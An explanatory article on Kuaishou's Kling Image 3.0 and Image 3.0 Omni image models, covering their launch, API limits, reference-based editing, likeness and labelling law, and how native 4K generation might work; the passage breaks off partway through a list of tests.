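# Kling Image 3.0 and Image 3.0 Omni: references, 4K output, image series and use in video

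## What Kling released in February 2026

Kling Image 3.0 and Kling Image 3.0 Omni are models that generate images from a written description (the prompt), existing images, or both. The Chinese company Kuaishou released them in February 2026 alongside two video models, Video 3.0 and Video 3.0 Omni. Customers use all four through Kling's website or an API, which lets other software send requests. The models are closed, so nobody outside the company can download or inspect them.

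Image 3.0 is the standard image model. Omni adds 4K output (roughly 4,000 pixels across) and Image Series Mode, which returns two to nine connected pictures from one request. A successor, Kling Image 4.0, was out by 21 November 2026, when Leiphone published an article on its design abilities, *当 Kling Image 4.0 自己出设计方案，生图的门槛又变了！*.

### Kuaishou, Kling and the launch

Kuaishou Technology is based in Beijing and listed in Hong Kong. Bernama's *Kuaishou Launches Kling AI 3.0 Models, Elevating AI Video Creation* (2026), a news agency report that relays Kuaishou's own statement, describes the company as a content community and social platform. Its generative AI business, Kling AI, launched in June 2024 with a video model and has remained centred on video. When the 3.0 models launched, the company reported more than 60 million creators, 600 million videos and 30,000 business customers. Huanqiu's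 *可灵3.0系列模型正式上线 真实感和叙事能力全面升级* (2026), a Chinese launch report, adds annualised revenue of $240 million as of December 2025. In its press release, Kling AI (2026) gave no count of images and covered the two image models in one short paragraph. The useful detail about them is in user guides and API reference pages.

Accounts of the launch give two dates, 4 and 5 February. *Kling 3.0 Release*, a blog post by the vendor gaga.art, gives the launch time as 11 p.m. Beijing time on 4 February. If that time is right, time zones do not explain the discrepancy, because it was also 4 February in Europe and the Americas. Kling AI's *Kling IMAGE 3.0 Model User Guide* (2026) is dated 4 February, while the press release was issued from Beijing on 5 February. The launch probably took place on the night of 4 February, and the announcement followed on 5 February.

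At first, only subscribers to Ultra, Kling's most expensive plan at a list price of $180 a month, could use the models. (Huanqiu reported that access went to 黑金, or "black gold", members, apparently the same tier on the Chinese service.) Kling promised everyone else access "soon" in its press release, without giving a date. The Decoder's *Chinese AI video model Kling 3.0 takes another step* reported that the YouTube channel Theoretically Media, which had early access, expected the other plans to follow within a week. It is unclear whether they did. A later Kling AI fact sheet, with API prices checked on 29 May 2026, lists 4K images in every paid plan, starting with Standard at a list price of $10 a month.

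API access also came after the launch. In early February, The Decoder reported that Kling had given no details of it. By 19 March, a third-party seller of Kling access had revised its reference page, *Generate Images with Omni* (2025), to cover the new model. Developers could also use both image models through Alibaba Cloud, whose *Kling* page includes a sample response timestamped 27 March 2026. The API was therefore probably working by that date, and it may have opened weeks earlier.

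### How a text-to-image model works

Most image generators of this kind use diffusion, a method that turns random noise into a picture through many small corrections. The description below covers the general method, and Kuaishou may depart from it in ways that outsiders cannot see.

A text encoder, a neural network trained on language, splits the prompt into short pieces (tokens) and converts each into a list of numbers. The list for a word depends on the words around it, so "bank" gets different numbers in a prompt about a river than in one about a loan. The part of the system that makes the picture receives the prompt as these lists.

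That part usually works on a compressed version of the picture, because the full picture has too many pixels. Another network, an autoencoder, compresses pictures into a much smaller grid of numbers and can expand such a grid back into a picture. A common design shrinks each side eightfold, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128 cells. Each cell holds several numbers that summarise the colour, edges and texture in a patch of 64 pixels. Engineers call the set of possible grids the latent space.

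Training happens in this compressed space. Take the grid *x* of a real, captioned picture, and a grid *ε* of pure random noise of the same size. Choose a number *t* between 0 and 1 and mix them:

*z* = (1 − *t*)*x* + *tε*

At *t* = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, and at *t* = 1 nothing but noise remains. The network receives *z*, *t* and the encoded caption, and must estimate *ε* − *x*, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. A training program compares the estimate with the true direction and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of captioned pictures. (Older systems estimate the noise itself, and mix by a different formula, but the idea is the same.)

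To make a new picture, the system starts at *t* = 1 with fresh noise and the user's prompt. The network estimates the direction towards noise, and the system takes a small step the opposite way. They repeat this, often for a few dozen steps, until *t* reaches 0. Early steps settle the broad layout and later ones the detail. The autoencoder then expands the finished grid into pixels. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so one prompt can yield nine distinct results, which need not show the same person.

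Kling's API has a field for negative prompts, which list things to keep out of an image, on the endpoint (the address for requests) that serves Image 3.0. The field is unavailable when the request includes a reference image, a picture supplied with the prompt to specify a face, object, style or setting. Kling has not said how the field works internally. Many systems strengthen the prompt's influence by making two estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerating the difference between them. A system can apply a negative prompt by using the unwanted description in place of the empty prompt and steering away from it.

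Kling AI says its image and video generators are diffusion transformers. This type of network divides a compressed version of the image or video into small patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. A mechanism called attention lets each patch use information from every other patch and from the prompt. Reference images can be added as extra patches, which is one common way for a model to carry a face from a photograph into a new scene. This method would suit Kling's Multi-modal Visual Language (MVL), the company's name for instructions that mix text and images.

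Little is known about the architecture beyond its name. The fact sheet and the API reference do not give the model size, describe the training data or explain how the image models process references. When the models launched, The Decoder noted that no technical documentation was available yet. The Kling team had published a paper on its Kling Omni models in December 2025, about two months before the 3.0 release, so the paper cannot show what changed in 3.0.

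### From Kolors and Image O1 to the 3.0 models

Kling's image generation grew out of Kolors, an image technology. Kuaishou's Large Model Algorithm Team developed both Kolors and the Kling video technology in-house, and Kling AI describes its service as based on the two in a copy of its API overview. Kling's price list still uses the Kolors name for two tools that put chosen clothes on a person in a photo.

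The later steps are clearest in Kling's developer pricing. With the earliest image model, kling-v1, a user could supply one picture to guide the whole result. Version 1.5 added separate options for keeping a person's face and keeping a whole subject. Version 2 added restyling and let users combine several pictures in one request. Kling AI's *Image Generation*, the API reference for these models, lists a setting from 0 to 1 for how closely the output should follow a reference, but only for the two oldest versions. For Image 3.0, Kling advises users to state the role of each reference in words.

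Image O1, the immediate predecessor, could generate images from text, generate them from other images, and edit them, all in one model. It accepted up to ten references per request, counting both images and elements, which are characters or objects a user has saved in Kling's library under an ID. Its maximum output resolution was 2K.

Almost all the documented features that are new since O1 belong to Image 3.0 Omni. *Generate Images with Omni* lists 4K output, a setting that picks the aspect ratio automatically, and the series mode. Kling AI's user guide describes Image 3.0 as a single tool for creating pictures, editing them in plain language and recombining up to ten references, all of which O1 could already do. The company claims that Image 3.0 does these things better, with more stable subjects, more exact edits and closer control of style. The guide supports this with sample pictures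 that Kling chose, which show what the model can produce but not how often it fails.

The two new models appear to continue separate product lines in the API. Image 3.0 shares an endpoint with the numbered models back to kling-v1, while Image 3.0 Omni shares one with Image O1, which is still the default there. Kling may have grouped the models this way only because it was convenient for the software design. In its press release, Kling traced the whole 3.0 family to its O1 and 2.6 series but did not say which image model came from which series.

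### Image 3.0 and Omni side by side

Kling's promotional pages are vague about the differences between the two models. Kling AI's *Kling IMAGE 3.0 and IMAGE 3.0 Omni* (2026), a comparison from June, gives no resolution for Image 3.0 and refers readers to what the product currently shows. The API pages have to be exact, since a program that sends an unsupported value may get an error. The table therefore follows the API pages, mainly *Image Generation* and Kling AI's *Omni Image Generation*.

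| | Image 3.0 | Image 3.0 Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the API | kling-v3 | kling-v3-omni |
| Inputs | Prompt of up to 2,500 characters; separate negative prompt for text-only requests; one reference image; saved elements | Prompt of up to 2,500 characters, which may include what to avoid; several reference images; saved elements |
| Number of references | One image plus elements, ten in total | Images and elements in any mix, ten in total |
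| Resolutions | 1K, 2K | 1K, 2K, 4K |
| Images per request | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 separate images, or one series |
| Series output | No | 2 to 9 images; 4 by default, or a number the system picks |
| Aspect ratios | Eight, from 9:16 to 21:9 | The same eight, or automatic |

Two rows conflict with what Kling has said elsewhere. The user guide allows ten reference images for Image 3.0, but the model's API endpoint accepts only one, and Alibaba Cloud also gives a limit of one input image. Developers can use saved elements for the remaining nine references, but not separate images. The guide describes Kling's own app, so the two limits can both be correct, one for the app and the other for the API. The press release attributed 2K and 4K output to the two models together, but the API offers 4K only on Omni.

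Some limits also depend on the seller. Kling lists eight aspect ratios, but Alibaba Cloud offers three (16:9, 9:16 and 1:1), and its page covers only customers in its Beijing region.

The row on images per request covers two different features. Omni can generate nine separate images, each made independently, and according to Alibaba Cloud these share no more than a similar style. It can also generate a series of nine, which is supposed to keep the same characters and scenes and continue a story from one image to the next. Image 3.0 can only generate separate images.

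A request to either model runs as a queued job. The developer's program submits the prompt, receives a task number, and checks back until the pictures are ready. Alibaba Cloud says the wait is typically one to two minutes, although the job in its sample response, which produced two 1,024 × 1,024-pixel images, took about 23 seconds. Kling deletes the results after 30 days.

### Where "continuous shooting" comes from

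In its launch report, The Decoder called Omni's series function "a new continuous shooting mode" for images, without explaining the term. It listed the mode as a Kling 3.0 feature alongside 4K output and "more cinematic visuals", a phrase it attributed to the company.

Chinese coverage does not use The Decoder's phrase "continuous shooting". Huanqiu's report does not contain 连拍, the usual Chinese word for continuous shooting on a camera. It uses 分镜图 (storyboard images) and 系列组图 (sets of images in a series) instead. Alibaba Cloud uses "storyboard mode" for the setting whose API value is "series". Kling AI's English-language guide from August, *Kling Image 3.0 Omni* (2026), uses "AI Image Series Mode".

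The phrase "continuous shooting" almost certainly means Image Series Mode, because that is the only new function Kling documents for making several linked pictures with the 3.0 image models. Kling's price list also includes AI Multi-Shot, but as a separate product. The English wording may be a loose translation in Kling's own announcement, since The Decoder was quoting the company in the same sentence. The name is awkward because continuous shooting on a camera records one moment in a burst of nearly identical frames, while a series from Omni can change the framing, lighting and action between pictures.

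## How the models use references and edit pictures

Kling's image models take the same kind of request for editing a photograph as for placing the person in it somewhere new. The user supplies one or more pictures with written instructions, and the result depends heavily on how well the instructions connect to the pictures.

### What goes into a request

Kling AI gives the most exact account in its API reference for Image 3.0 Omni. Suppose a clothing shop wants to show a new coat on the woman who poses for its catalogue, in a street it has photographed. The shop has already saved the woman as an element in Kling's library, so its software sends a prompt, a photograph of the coat, a photograph of the street, and the element's ID.

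The prompt has to make clear which picture supplies what, so Kling's API uses numbered tags. `<<<image_1>>>` stands for the first photograph in the list and `<<<image_2>>>` for the second, and elements have their own tags. The shop's prompt would amount to "the woman in element 1 wears the coat in image 1 and walks down the street in image 2", with a tag in place of each numbered item. *Generate Images with Omni* describes a seller's service in which customers type @image_1 instead and software converts it to Kling's tag. The seller limits prompts to 1,700 characters, while Kling allows 2,500.

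The tag format varies across Kling's own samples. One puts two pairs of brackets around the name instead of three, and another calls an element object_1. Alibaba Cloud's sample prompt has no tags and just uses "reference image 1" and "reference image 2". The numbering probably matters more than the punctuation, but a developer would have to test that.

Each reference image must be a JPEG or PNG file of no more than 10 MB. Both sides must be at least 300 pixels, and the longer side can be at most two and a half times the shorter. Alibaba Cloud also limits each side to 8,000 pixels and does not accept images with transparency.

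An element counts as one of the ten references even if it contains several pictures. According to *Kling Create Element*, a reference page from the reseller GMI Cloud, a user creates an element from one frontal picture and one to three pictures from other angles. Ten elements could therefore contain up to forty pictures, but Kling does not explain whether the image models use all of them.

A user with a single photograph can have AI generate the other angles. *Create element*, from the same seller as *Generate Images with Omni*, describes an option that produces up to three further elements this way and suggests deleting any bad ones. That is worth doing. A photograph of a face from the front contains little information about the back of the head, so the extra views are partly guesses, and a wrong guess would carry over into every picture that uses the element. (Users can also make elements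 from short video clips, but these work only in video generation.)

With so many references, it is easy to leave one out of the prompt. Kling AI's *Kling IMAGE 3.0 Omni User Guide* (2026) includes a fashion shot whose prompt assigns a car, a person, a dog and various clothes to pictures numbered up to 9 but never mentions image 6.

### Words and pictures as one context

Kling calls this way of giving instructions Multi-modal Visual Language (MVL), a name that describes what the user does more than how the software works. The Kling Team's *Kling-Omni Technical Report* (2025) argues that text is poor at conveying exact positions, appearances and timing. For example, a user could write a page describing a particular face and still get a different one. In MVL, the sentence provides the structure of the request, and the pictures supply what is hard to put into words.

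A network still has to combine the two. *VInO* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this in an open system called VINO, which generates and edits both images and videos. Three of the six authors work on the Kling team, and the lead author was an intern there. VINO is not a version of Kling, because it starts from other companies' networks.

VINO first labels the reference pictures "Image 1", "Image 2" and so on, and puts the user's text after them. A vision-language model, a network trained on both text and pictures, then processes the whole sequence, so the numbers that represent "the hat in Image 2" depend on the hat in the picture as well as on the words.

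This step loses detail. The vision-language model's output may be enough to identify a red hat with a wide brim, but not to reproduce its stitching. VINO therefore also feeds each reference's latent grid directly into the diffusion transformer, alongside the noisy grid that will become the new picture. Every patch of the new picture can then draw on the text, the general content of the references and their fine detail.

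The transformer now has two versions of each reference and needs to match them up. VINO puts the same start and end markers around both versions of a picture. According to Chen and colleagues, this reduces identity swapping, in which one person gets another's face, and attribute leakage, in which a feature such as hair colour spreads to the wrong subject.

References take a lot of computation to process, because attention compares every patch with every other. If ten references and the output all have the same number of patches, the transformer handles 11 times as many patches as it would for the output alone, and 11 × 11 = 121 times as many pairs. Chen and colleagues list the resulting delay as one of VINO's limitations. Kling may have set its limit of ten references for this reason, though it has not said so.

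Exaggerating the difference between two estimates can strengthen the influence of references as well as that of a prompt. If *v*₀ is the estimate without the references and *v*ᵣ the one with them, the system in its simplest form uses

*v* = *v*₀ + *s*(*v*ᵣ − *v*₀)

When *s* is 1, this is just the estimate with references. Chen and colleagues compared values of 1, 1.5 and 2 in video. Higher values kept the subject closer to the reference picture, but values that were too high froze the video. In a still image, the likely equivalent is a person who keeps the pose and expression of the reference photograph when the prompt asks for new ones.

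Like VINO, Kling-Omni, the video model that Kling sells as O1, processes text and visual tokens together in a diffusion transformer. Before that, a multimodal language model called the prompt enhancer rewrites the request. The Kling team trained it to work out what the user wants and to phrase it like the captions in the training data. According to the team, the enhancer helps the model better preserve identity, layout and colour. Kling-Omni's training also included image editing and generation from references, partly with examples that Kuaishou's own image-editing models had produced.

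The *Kling-Omni Technical Report* covers an earlier video model, so how much of this applies to Image 3.0 has to be inferred. Kling describes the image models in the same MVL terms, so they probably use a shared context for text and pictures. There is less evidence that they use any particular component, such as VINO's markers or Kling-Omni's enhancer. If Image 3.0 does have an enhancer, it changes the user's prompt before the generator receives it, which could explain why some results seem to ignore the exact wording.

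### Editing by instruction

In its guide to Image 3.0, Kling AI recommends this formula for edits: "Keep everything else unchanged, modify [ ] to [ ]." The first blank is for the thing to edit and the second is for the result.

One of the guide's sample pictures contains a cat, a table, a blue cup, a bowl of cookies, a flowerpot and curtains. To make the cup red, a user uploads the picture and writes "Keep everything else unchanged, change the blue cup to a red one." In a system like VINO, the vision-language model links "the blue cup" to part of the picture, and the latent grid supplies the detail of the rest. The diffusion transformer then generates the entire picture again from noise. It has learned to reproduce most of the original and change the part named in the prompt, in this case the cup.

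If Image 3.0 works in this way, "keep everything else unchanged" is only an instruction, which the model can follow well or badly. The model also should not follow it literally, because a glossy table would reflect the cup, and the reflection has to turn red too. The model has to identify which parts of the scene depend on the cup.

A mask would more firmly guarantee that the rest of the picture stays the same, because the user paints over the area to change and the software can keep every pixel outside it. It is unclear whether Kling offers this. Kling AI's fact sheet lists mask-based editing as a feature of Image 3.0 Omni. Its March post, *Kling Image 3.0 Advanced* (2026), describes a mask, a slider from 0 to 1 for how much to redraw, and an adjustable weight for each reference. The Omni API reference includes none of these in its request fields. The March post is also unreliable on other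 points. It attributes the image model's 4K output to Video 3.0 Omni and gives a prompt limit of 2,000 characters. In its June comparison of the two models, Kling AI tells users to describe the target area in words and does not mention masks. The app may have a masking tool that the API lacks, but developers should not count on one.

Kling also warns against vague instructions. Its example of a bad prompt is "Switch the boy's head and feet direction", which it says has a high chance of producing the wrong output. The prompt could mean turning the boy upside down, turning him to face the other way, or bending him so that his head and feet trade places. Kling's improved version, "Rotate the boy in the image so that his head is facing downward", specifies one action and the boy's final position.

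When a position is hard to describe, the user can draw on the picture. The guide shows three kinds of mark:

- An arrow can point at a person to delete. It can also show where the camera should stand, or the colour and direction of a light.
- A selection marks one or more areas. One sample prompt adds flowers from a second picture to every selected area.
- A doodle gives a rough shape for the model to turn into a hat, a pose or a background.

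In December 2025 the Kling team described arrows and boxes as an experiment in its video model and said customers could not use them yet. By February the guide to Image 3.0 included them.

Other edits change the whole picture. For style transfer, the user supplies two pictures and asks the model to change the style of Image 1 to that of Image 2, or names a style or material, such as watercolour, embroidery or glass. Kling suggests describing the brushwork, colour and composition to carry over. The guide also has one-line prompts for changing the camera's angle, its height and how much of the subject is in view. The Omni guide adds focal lengths from 24 to 200 mm and prompts for relighting a scene from above or behind. One of its examples sets a wall to an exact colour code.

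These requests differ in how much the model has to make up. Making the colours warmer mostly uses what is already in the picture, but showing the subject from behind may require the model to invent a back that the photograph doesn't show. The result can look sharp and convincing and still be wrong about the real person or product. For a product, it would be safer to supply a photograph of the back.

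### How references and edits fail

Faces are the hardest thing to preserve because people notice small errors in them. A generated person can have the right hair, age and clothes and still not look like the person in the reference, a problem called identity drift. In its March post, Kling promises subjects that remain "identical" but gives no measurements.

Chen and colleagues report results for an older model, Kling 1.6, on OpenS2V, an outside benchmark that tests how well video models follow reference pictures. Its face-similarity score compares the face in the video with the one in the reference, and higher is better. Kling 1.6 scored 40.1, in the middle of the eight systems compared, which ranged from 30.4 to 55.1. The score provides little evidence about Image 3.0, because Kling 1.6 dates from December 2024 and preserving a face is harder in video than in a still picture. The results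 do show that preserving faces was still a problem for the whole field.

When a request includes several people, the model may also mix them up. In a demanding example from the Image 3.0 guide, a boy from one picture copies a fox pose from a third picture, while a girl from a second picture copies a rabbit pose from the third. A model could preserve both faces and still give each child the wrong pose. VINO's markers are meant to prevent such errors, but the evidence that they do is limited. Chen and colleagues showed distorted opening frames in videos made without the markers, but did not count how often identities were swapped.

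For edits, the best available guide is how comparable models perform. Chen and colleagues compared VINO with eight other models on two benchmarks, ImgEdit and GEdit, in which AI models grade the results. ImgEdit scores are out of five and GEdit scores are out of ten. The table shows six of the nine models.

| Model | ImgEdit average | Removing something | Several edits at once | GEdit: replacing a subject | GEdit: changing the style |
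|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4 | 4.46 | 4.47 | 4.29 | 8.45 | 7.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 4.30 | 4.39 | 3.88 | 8.12 | 6.75 |
| GPT-4o | 4.30 | 4.09 | 4.10 | 8.06 | 7.34 |
| VINO | 4.18 | 4.37 | 4.36 | 7.30 | 7.29 |
| FLUX Kontext Dev | 4.09 | 3.85 | 3.48 | 7.01 | 5.91 |
| Bagel | 3.20 | 2.62 | 2.38 | 7.31 | 6.04 |

All nine models scored lower for changing a style than for replacing a subject, although VINO's gap was only 0.01. Five of the nine, not including VINO, did worst on instructions that combined several edits. VINO's developers chose the comparison, so its scores deserve some caution. Most of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

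The Kling team recommends putting several changes into one request, because errors build up when a user keeps editing the result of the previous edit. That makes sense if the system regenerates the whole picture each time, since a face or background could shift with every edit. But the benchmark results suggest that many models follow combined instructions less well than single ones. A reasonable compromise is to group changes that belong together, such as a coat and its matching hat, and to start each new attempt from the original picture.

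Averages like these also hide damage outside the edited area. A model might turn the cup red, as asked, but also slightly alter the cat's markings, and a grader looking at the cup could miss the change. Users who need the rest of the picture unchanged can compare the two pictures pixel by pixel, or paste the edited area back into the original with ordinary software.

### Likeness, copyright and labels

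The same functions make it easy to use other people's faces and artwork. Kling's guide to Image 3.0 offers ready-made prompts for the styles of Pixar, Ghibli, Marvel, *The Simpsons*, Barbie and My Little Pony. The Omni guide adds Disney animation, *Family Guy* and *Rick and Morty*. Both guides include the style of the painter Wu Guanzhong, who died in 2010. These names appear in the same lists as watercolour and pixel art, with no note about permission.

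Copyright generally protects particular works and characters, not styles, so a soft watercolour portrait that recalls Ghibli is safer than a picture of a Ghibli character. Some of Kling's examples go beyond style. A sample portrait prompt for Image 3.0 includes Disneyland scenery, a Minnie headband and Mickey gloves. The Omni guide shows three original film scenes, each beside a picture that Omni generated from a long description of what appears to be the same shot. Recreating the people, setting and composition of a particular frame is much closer to copying a work than borrowing a style is.

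Kling's fact sheet lists commercial use as a feature of every paid plan and describes the free plan as suited to personal, non-commercial use. A paid plan can give a customer Kling's permission for commercial use, but not rights that belong to Disney or to the person in a photograph.

Consent is the main legal question when images show real people. The guides show how to turn a portrait into an ID photo, combine two people's portraits into a selfie, and replace one man's face with another's. The API request has no field for recording that the person agreed. China's Civil Code generally requires consent to make or publish someone's likeness, and specifically covers digital forgery. Kling screens uploads. *Generate Images with Omni* reproduces an error message about content that appears to violate the community guidelines, and warns that such refusals are hard to distinguish from server faults.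 The message does not specify whether the filter checks for real people, famous characters or something else.

Labels are meant to help viewers recognise pictures made with AI. Kling's visible watermark is optional through the API. Alibaba Cloud leaves it off by default and describes it as the words "Kling AI" in the bottom-right corner. A customer who turns it on receives both a marked picture and a clean one.

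China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025, require a hidden label in the file's metadata and, for many kinds of realistic content, a visible label as well. A provider may omit the visible label when a user asks, if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and it keeps a record for at least six months. So an optional watermark can be legal in China if Kling meets those conditions.

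The Image 3.0 guide lists "Remove watermark" among its further edits, along with colourising old photographs. Removing watermarks has innocent uses, such as cleaning up one's own pictures, but the Chinese rules forbid maliciously removing AI labels or supplying tools for that purpose. The guide does not say whether the model blocks the removal of an AI label, or of a photographer's mark from a picture that the user has not paid for.

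The EU's AI Act relies less on visible marks. Article 50 requires the provider of an image generator to mark its output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses the generator professionally to make a deepfake (a realistic but false picture of a real person, place or event) must disclose that it is artificial, though the duties are lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators on the market before 2 August 2026 until February 2027 to add the machine-readable mark, so the deadline for a model released in February 2026 depends on the proposal's outcome.

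The hidden label matters more than the words in the corner for the provider's duty under both sets of rules. Neither Kling's API reference for Omni nor Alibaba Cloud's page mentions a hidden label, but the files may still contain one. Anyone with a newly generated picture could check its metadata, although a mark embedded in the pixels would be harder to find without Kling's own detector.

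## What 2K and 4K output means

Kling names its 1K, 2K and 4K settings after the side length of a square picture, which is 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 pixels. Other shapes at each setting have roughly the same total number of pixels, so a widescreen picture is wider and shorter than the square.

Kling's API reference gives only labels such as "2K" and "4K". The exact sizes come from *Kling IMAGE O3*, a page by the reseller Runware, which calls Image 3.0 Omni "O3".

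| Aspect ratio | 1K | 2K | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1,024 × 1,024 | 2,048 × 2,048 | 4,096 × 4,096 |
| 4:3 | 1,168 × 880 | 2,336 × 1,760 | 4,736 × 3,520 |
| 3:2 | 1,248 × 832 | 2,496 × 1,664 | 4,992 × 3,328 |
| 16:9 | 1,360 × 768 | 2,720 × 1,536 | 5,440 × 3,072 |
| 21:9 | 1,552 × 656 | 3,104 × 1,312 | 6,272 × 2,688 |

The portrait formats (3:4, 2:3 and 9:16) swap width and height. Two of the 1K sizes, 1,024 × 1,024 and 1,360 × 768, also appear in Alibaba Cloud's reference. Runware is the only source here for the 2K and 4K sizes.

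At 16:9, a 4K still has about 16.7 million pixels, twice as many as a 4K television frame of 3,840 × 2,160. Runware's *Kling Video 3.0 Omni 4K* lists that same frame size for Kling's 4K video. The still is also slightly taller in proportion than the video frame, by about 8 pixels when both are 3,840 pixels wide.

### Which model offers 4K

Only Image 3.0 Omni has native 4K output. Kling AI's press release and March post are unclear about this. The post opens by listing native 4K as a feature of Image 3.0, but its answers to common questions list it as a feature of Image 3.0 Omni. Kling was probably using "Image 3.0" as a name for the whole family.

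Kling AI's developer pages agree that Image 3.0 has a maximum output of 2K. *Image Models*, a table of what each model supports, lists 1K and 2K for Image 3.0 and 1K, 2K and 4K for Omni. The company's fact sheet also gives 2K as the maximum for Image 3.0 and has no 4K price for it. Runware's *Kling IMAGE 3.0* is inconsistent in the same way as Kling's March post. Its description gives a range of 2K to 4K, but its list of supported sizes stops at 2K. The list is the better guide because it determines which requests Runware accepts.

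According to *Generate Images with Omni*, 4K also requires a "VIP" account. Kling uses "vip" as its internal code for Standard, its cheapest paid plan.

### Why large pictures are hard to generate

Doubling an image's width and height quadruples its pixels, so a 4K square image has 16 times as many pixels as a 1K one. Computation can grow much faster than the pixel count, because attention operates on pairs of patches.

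Kling's design is unpublished, so the figures below illustrate a common open design. The image is usually compressed eightfold along each side, and the transformer groups the resulting cells two by two, so each patch, or token, covers 16 by 16 pixels. A 4K square image (4,096 by 4,096 pixels) therefore has 65,536 tokens. *UltraImageGen* (2025) gives the same count for 4K versions of the open model FLUX.1.

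| Square picture | Pixels | Tokens | Token pairs | Total work, 1K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 1.0 million | 4,096 | 17 million | 1 |
| 2K | 4.2 million | 16,384 | 268 million | about 6 |
| 4K | 16.8 million | 65,536 | 4.3 billion | about 60 |

The number of pairs grows 256-fold from 1K to 4K, but the total work grows less, because a transformer also does a lot of processing on each token separately. With *N* tokens and *d* numbers per token, that separate processing takes about 12*Nd*² multiplications in a standard layer, and comparing the tokens takes about 2*N*²*d*. The total is therefore

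12*Nd*² (1 + *N*/6*d*)

The last column of the table uses *d* = 3,072, the width of FLUX.1. The comparisons take about a fifth as much work as everything else at 1K, and three and a half times as much at 4K.

Every width and height in Runware's lists is a multiple of 16, which would suit tokens of this size. Many other generators have the same restriction, so this is only weak evidence about Kling.

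Besides needing more computing power, a model has to learn what large pictures look like. A model trained at 1K has only processed grids of 64 by 64 tokens. If a user asks for a picture that needs a 256 by 256 grid, the model may fill the space as though it were several ordinary pictures, and a portrait can come out with two heads.

Training an image model on large photographs improves its output. *4KLSDB* (2026) presents a collection of captioned 4K pictures and uses it to give the open model Sana extra training. An automatic score for visible faults, where lower is better, fell from 5.21 to 4.63, and a score for how well the picture matches the prompt rose from 28.62 to 29.27. Both scores were calculated on 1,024-pixel pieces of the output, so they measure fine detail better than overall composition. In blind comparisons, the gain in matching the prompt was small, with people preferring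 the retrained version 52.29% of the time.

### Ways to reach 4K

One way is to run the whole process at 4K and reduce the computation attention needs. With local attention, for example, each token exchanges information only with its neighbours. If the neighbourhood is 64 by 64 tokens, a 4K square needs about 268 million pairs, the same as full attention at 2K. But distant parts of the picture may be inconsistent, so a long wall might be lit from the left at one end and from the right at the other.

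Linear attention avoids comparing pairs altogether. Ordinary attention starts from three tables, *Q*, *K* and *V*, with one row per token. It multiplies *Q* by *K* to get a table of *N* × *N* comparisons, adjusts that table, and uses it to mix the rows of *V*. Linear attention changes the adjustment so that the order of multiplication can change too:

(*QK*ᵀ)*V* becomes *Q*(*K*ᵀ*V*)

The product in the second pair of brackets is only *d* × *d*, however large the picture is. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but fitting them all into one small table can blur the differences between them. Sana uses this method. PixArt-Σ, another open model that generates 4K directly, merges tokens before comparing them. *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) cites both systems.

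Stronger compression reduces the number of tokens. Sana's autoencoder shrinks each side 32-fold instead of eightfold, so a square 4K image needs only 16,384 tokens. But each cell then has to represent 1,024 pixels, so small lettering or eyelashes may smear when the autoencoder expands the grid, and more denoising steps cannot fix this smearing.

Tiling splits the picture into pieces that the model can handle at its usual size. Covering a 4K square with 1K tiles that overlap by half takes 49 tiles. Processing them involves about a fifth as many token pairs as full attention over the whole picture. But if every tile gets the same prompt, the model may put a separate subject in several of them. Neighbouring tiles can also differ in colour or texture, leaving visible seams.

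A different approach is to generate a small picture and enlarge it. Simple software calculates each new pixel from its neighbours, which gives a soft picture with no new detail. A refining stage, often called super-resolution, uses another network to add the detail, and is common in video. The system in *Long-Horizon Audio-Visual Generation for Persistent Stories and Interactive Worlds* (2026) generates clips at about 720 lines, then restores fine texture at the final size. That later stage uses most of the computation needed to produce a clip.

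*Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) shows what such a stage adds. In an animated version of Valentin Serov's painting *Girl with Peaches*, plain enlargement left the crops looking much like the input. The full refining stage sharpened strands of hair and added texture to a bow, a fruit and the tablecloth. It produced more detail at four times the size than at two. In a tennis scene, it made the racket strings more distinct.

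Some of that texture has to be a guess, because the small picture did not contain it. This rarely matters for a peach, but an incorrect weave on a jacket could mislead someone thinking of buying it. Large upscalers can also add patterns that were not in the original picture. *OP4KSR* (2026), which enlarges pictures to 4K in one step without tiles, includes a way to suppress artefacts that repeat at regular intervals.

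### Is Kling's 4K native?

Kling calls Omni's 2K and 4K output native, but it has defined the word in two ways. In its March post, native means the model produces pixels at full scale during the diffusion process. In its August guide, it means the model does so from the beginning of that process. If Omni made a 1K picture, enlarged it and then ran more diffusion steps at 4K, it would arguably meet the March definition but not the August one.

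Generating images at 4K from the start is technically possible. *PixVerve* (2026) aims for native generation at 100 megapixels, about six times the size of Kling's 4K. It is unclear whether Kling generates its 4K images natively.

Kling's evidence consists of sample pictures. Its February user guide shows an original image next to 2K and 4K versions, with a close-up of each, but gives no method or measurements. In the March post, Kling argues that upscaling often blurs pores, fabric and fine hair. Simple enlargement does, but a refining stage can add such detail, as the *Kandinsky* crops show. Sharp hair in a 4K picture is therefore weak evidence that the model generated the picture natively.

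The image model may also have a refining stage, since the Kling team's technical report from December 2025 describes a separate super-resolution module in its Omni video model. But the image model may work differently, because a still needs far less computing than a clip with hundreds of frames.

Kling's pricing is also loosely consistent with a method that needs less computation than full attention. Kling charges twice as much for 4K as for 2K, while full attention in the illustration above would take about ten times the computation. But Kling charges the same for 1K and 2K, so its prices may have little to do with computing costs.

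The pixel sizes are a small clue in the other direction. At most aspect ratios, the 4K picture is exactly double the 2K one on each side. At 21:9, doubling would give 6,208 × 2,624, but Runware lists 6,272 × 2,688, which is a slightly different shape. The 4:3 size also differs slightly from an exact doubling. If Runware's list is right, Omni isn't simply doubling a finished 2K picture at those ratios, though it could still be refining a smaller picture of some other size.

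Outsiders could test the claim in several ways:

- They could measure the finest detail in a 4K file. A light stripe and a dark one next to it need at least two pixels, so a picture 4,096 pixels wide can hold up to 2,048 such pairs, and one 2,048 pixels wide can hold 1,024. If a 4K picture had almost nothing finer than 1,024 pairs across its width, it would probably be a simple enlargement. A refining stage that adds texture would pass this test.
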